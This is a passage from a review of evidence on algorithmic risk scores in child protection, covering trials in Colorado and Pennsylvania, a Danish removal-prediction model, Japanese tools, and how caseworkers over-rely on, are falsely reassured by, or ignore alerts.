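Grimon and Mills then counted the children's hospital visits throughout the state, starting 30 days after the report so that medical checks prompted by an investigation would not distort the count. Children whose teams could see the score had 21% fewer injury admissions (p = 0.068, 95% confidence interval from about 43% fewer to 2% more). All six types of hospital visit that the researchers had chosen in advance, including visits linked to substance exposure, were also less frequent among these children. Recorded maltreatment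 was too rare to show a clear effect.

The researchers also combined the six measures into a "harm index", which fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). They had not preplanned this index, and one alternative way of combining the visits gives p = 0.10. The results suggest a real benefit, but a second trial could easily find a much smaller one. An abstract of another version by Grimon and Mills reports a 29% reduction in injuries for the same number of children, which is another reason not to rely heavily on the exact figure.

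The evidence on disparities is weaker. Differences in the harm index by race, ethnicity, sex and income shrank by roughly 50% to 80%, but none of these changes is statistically significant. An earlier draft reported a highly significant result, which the researchers have since traced to a problem with a software command. The trial included only about 170 Black children. Allegheny County's review cites a 2022 version of the study for a 56% reduction in the Black–white gap in injury hospitalisations, but that figure now deserves little weight.

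Teams that could see the score did not investigate more families overall, or high-scoring families more often. A possible explanation is that the score does not always match the need for a new investigation. The law requires an investigation of a clear allegation of sexual abuse, even if the child has no history and a low score. A long history may give a child a high score when the new complaint does not amount to maltreatment, and the agency may have investigated that family a few months earlier.

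Teams nevertheless seem to have made better choices about which families to investigate when they had the score. The children they decided not to investigate suffered less harm afterwards than those not investigated when the score was unavailable. Investigators also found injuries in about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% without the score. The benefit was concentrated in complicated cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes.

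Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved teams the effort of piecing together a family's history and left them more time to consider what had changed. This explanation is plausible, and words about time, such as "new" and "prior", became somewhat more common in the notes, but that is thin evidence. A reminder to look at the family's history might have worked as well, and the trial had no group that received a reminder without a score.

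The researchers also estimated what would have happened if the score alone had determined which families to investigate. Even under assumptions that favoured the algorithm, children would probably have done no better than with a team that could see the score. Relying on the score alone would also have led to more investigations of Hispanic and low-income families.

### Other tests of agency scores

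A second American trial had different results. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, studied 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, where supervisors received a score alongside the usual case records. For children at the highest predicted risk, giving supervisors the score led to more foster care placements and more services. Later maltreatment reports fell, and the researchers found no evidence of wider racial disparities.

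Fewer reports are encouraging, but the number of reports also depends on who is watching the family. A child's move to a foster home may lead to fewer reports about the parents, whether or not the move was right. The hospital records used in the Colorado trial avoid most of this problem. The number of new reports hardly changed in that trial, so reports alone would have shown no clear benefit.

Eckerd Rapid Safety Feedback, an American programme that also uses predictive modelling, did not reduce severe maltreatment among children already known to an agency, according to an evaluation cited in *Predictive risk modeling for child maltreatment detection and enhanced decision-making* (Rosholm, Bodilsen and colleagues, 2024).

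### The Danish model and the decision it copies

Rosholm and colleagues built their own model from 195,639 reports that Danish child protection services received between April 2016 and December 2017. After exclusions, they analysed 173,044. The model predicted whether the authorities would remove the child from home within four months, which happened in 3.35% of the test cases.

The best version had an AUC of 0.873, but it used data that Danish caseworkers are not allowed to consult, such as parents' income and criminal records. With only the data they can lawfully use, the AUC was 0.859. A model with just seven variables, six of which described past reports, services or removals, still reached about 0.82. These results suggest that removals follow fairly regular patterns, which a short case history captures well.

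The model's AUC of 0.873 measures only how well it agrees with caseworkers' past decisions to remove children, and these are the kind of decisions the researchers want to improve. If caseworkers overlook emotional abuse in well-off families, a more accurate model will reproduce that oversight more closely.

Rosholm and colleagues try to avoid this problem by looking at children whom the authorities left without help during the four-month investigation period but removed four to eight months after the report. They treat these cases as mistakes. About 60% of these children scored in the top fifth when the report arrived, so the model would have flagged many of them early.

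This is a sensible test, but some of those children may have become unsafe only after the first decision. The warnings would also have been very imprecise, since only about 6% of all reports with a score in the top fifth, including those where the family was already getting help, led to a removal during that later period. A caseworker would still have had to decide which of the many high-scoring families needed urgent action.

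Children in high-scoring reports also had almost six times the odds of being recorded as victims of a crime the following year, compared with children in low-scoring reports. Mental illness, broken bones and absence from school were more common among them too. As in Allegheny, this shows that the score identifies children in difficulty, but not the cause.

Deploying the model could create a feedback loop like the one in the Amsterdam design. Rosholm and colleagues warn that if the score influences caseworkers' decisions, retraining could make the model look more accurate without improving its detection of maltreatment. They had not tried the model on live cases, and Danish caseworkers were not using any such model in 2024.

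### Two Japanese systems

In 2022, a local child guidance centre in Mie prefecture, which handles child protection cases, assessed a report about a young girl. Its AI system gave a low estimate, 39%, of the need for temporary protective custody, and the centre left her at home. She died in May 2023, aged four, and the police arrested her mother. The prefecture said that staff had treated the percentage only as a reference.

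Nobody can tell from one case whether a higher number would have changed the decision. The 39% figure is also hard to interpret. If it was the share of similar children whom staff had taken into custody, it measured past decisions rather than the danger to this girl. If it was the chance of serious harm, it should have caused alarm. A caseworker who didn't know which it was, or the average for all reports, could easily have read it as "probably safe" because it was below 50%.

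Japan's Children and Families Agency developed a separate national tool at a cost of about one billion yen. According to the *Yomiuri Shimbun* newspaper in March 2025, the agency tested it on 100 past cases, and staff at child guidance centres considered about 60 of the scores doubtful, often because they were far too low. The agency shelved the tool before introducing it, so the test exposed the problem before any child could be affected. Staff can also be wrong, so 60% is not a true error rate, but caseworkers would have had little reason to trust a tool that so often contradicted them.

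### Over-reliance, false reassurance and ignored alerts

People can rely too much on a warning, ignore it, or take the absence of one as a sign of safety. These mistakes have different consequences, and the evidence for each comes from different sources.

The evidence that child protection workers follow warnings too readily is mixed. In Allegheny, screeners declined to investigate about a third of the reports that the tool had labelled mandatory, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to do so. In Colorado, a high score did not make an investigation more likely. The Northampton scores did lead to more placements, but the published summary cannot show how many of them were necessary.

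Default rules may influence people more than risk scores do. In Allegheny, the tool increased investigations mainly among the highest-scoring reports, which usually default to an investigation. Within this group, more investigations were not followed by a removal within six months, but fewer ended without a substantiated allegation. The removal measure suggests over-reliance on the tool, while the substantiation measure suggests better judgement.

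**False reassurance** is harder to study because nothing visible happens when a system gives no alert. The Mie case is a warning, but most of the systematic evidence is more reassuring. Allegheny's screeners investigated about 30% of the reports with the lowest displayed scores. In Wisconsin, Feldstein and colleagues found that staff reported 28 children with a negative screen and 21 with a positive one, so a negative screen did not stop them from acting.

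The Colorado trial provides the best evidence on whether low scores falsely reassure teams. Among children the teams did not investigate, average harm was lower when the score was available. It should have been higher if low scores had led teams to miss many children in danger. Teams could still have made a few serious mistakes without raising the average, and the risk of false reassurance may grow as staff who learned the job without a score retire.

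An alert may also fail to appear for technical reasons. Coding errors at Northwell prevented some alerts from reaching doctors for three months. Even after the errors were fixed, the researchers believe that some X-ray orders failed to set off alerts because nobody had entered them in the system. A doctor relying on the alerts would have had no way to tell whether a missing alert meant that the child was at low risk or that the alert rule had failed.

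Northwell also provides the clearest evidence of ignored alerts. More than 800 children set off an alert there, but doctors used the order set only 23 times. Many of the other children may not have needed the tests, so the gap doesn't show how often doctors were wrong. But staff disliked the alert, disagreed with its advice and often saw it too late. The Amsterdam pop-up would come even later, because it appears when the nurse closes the file.
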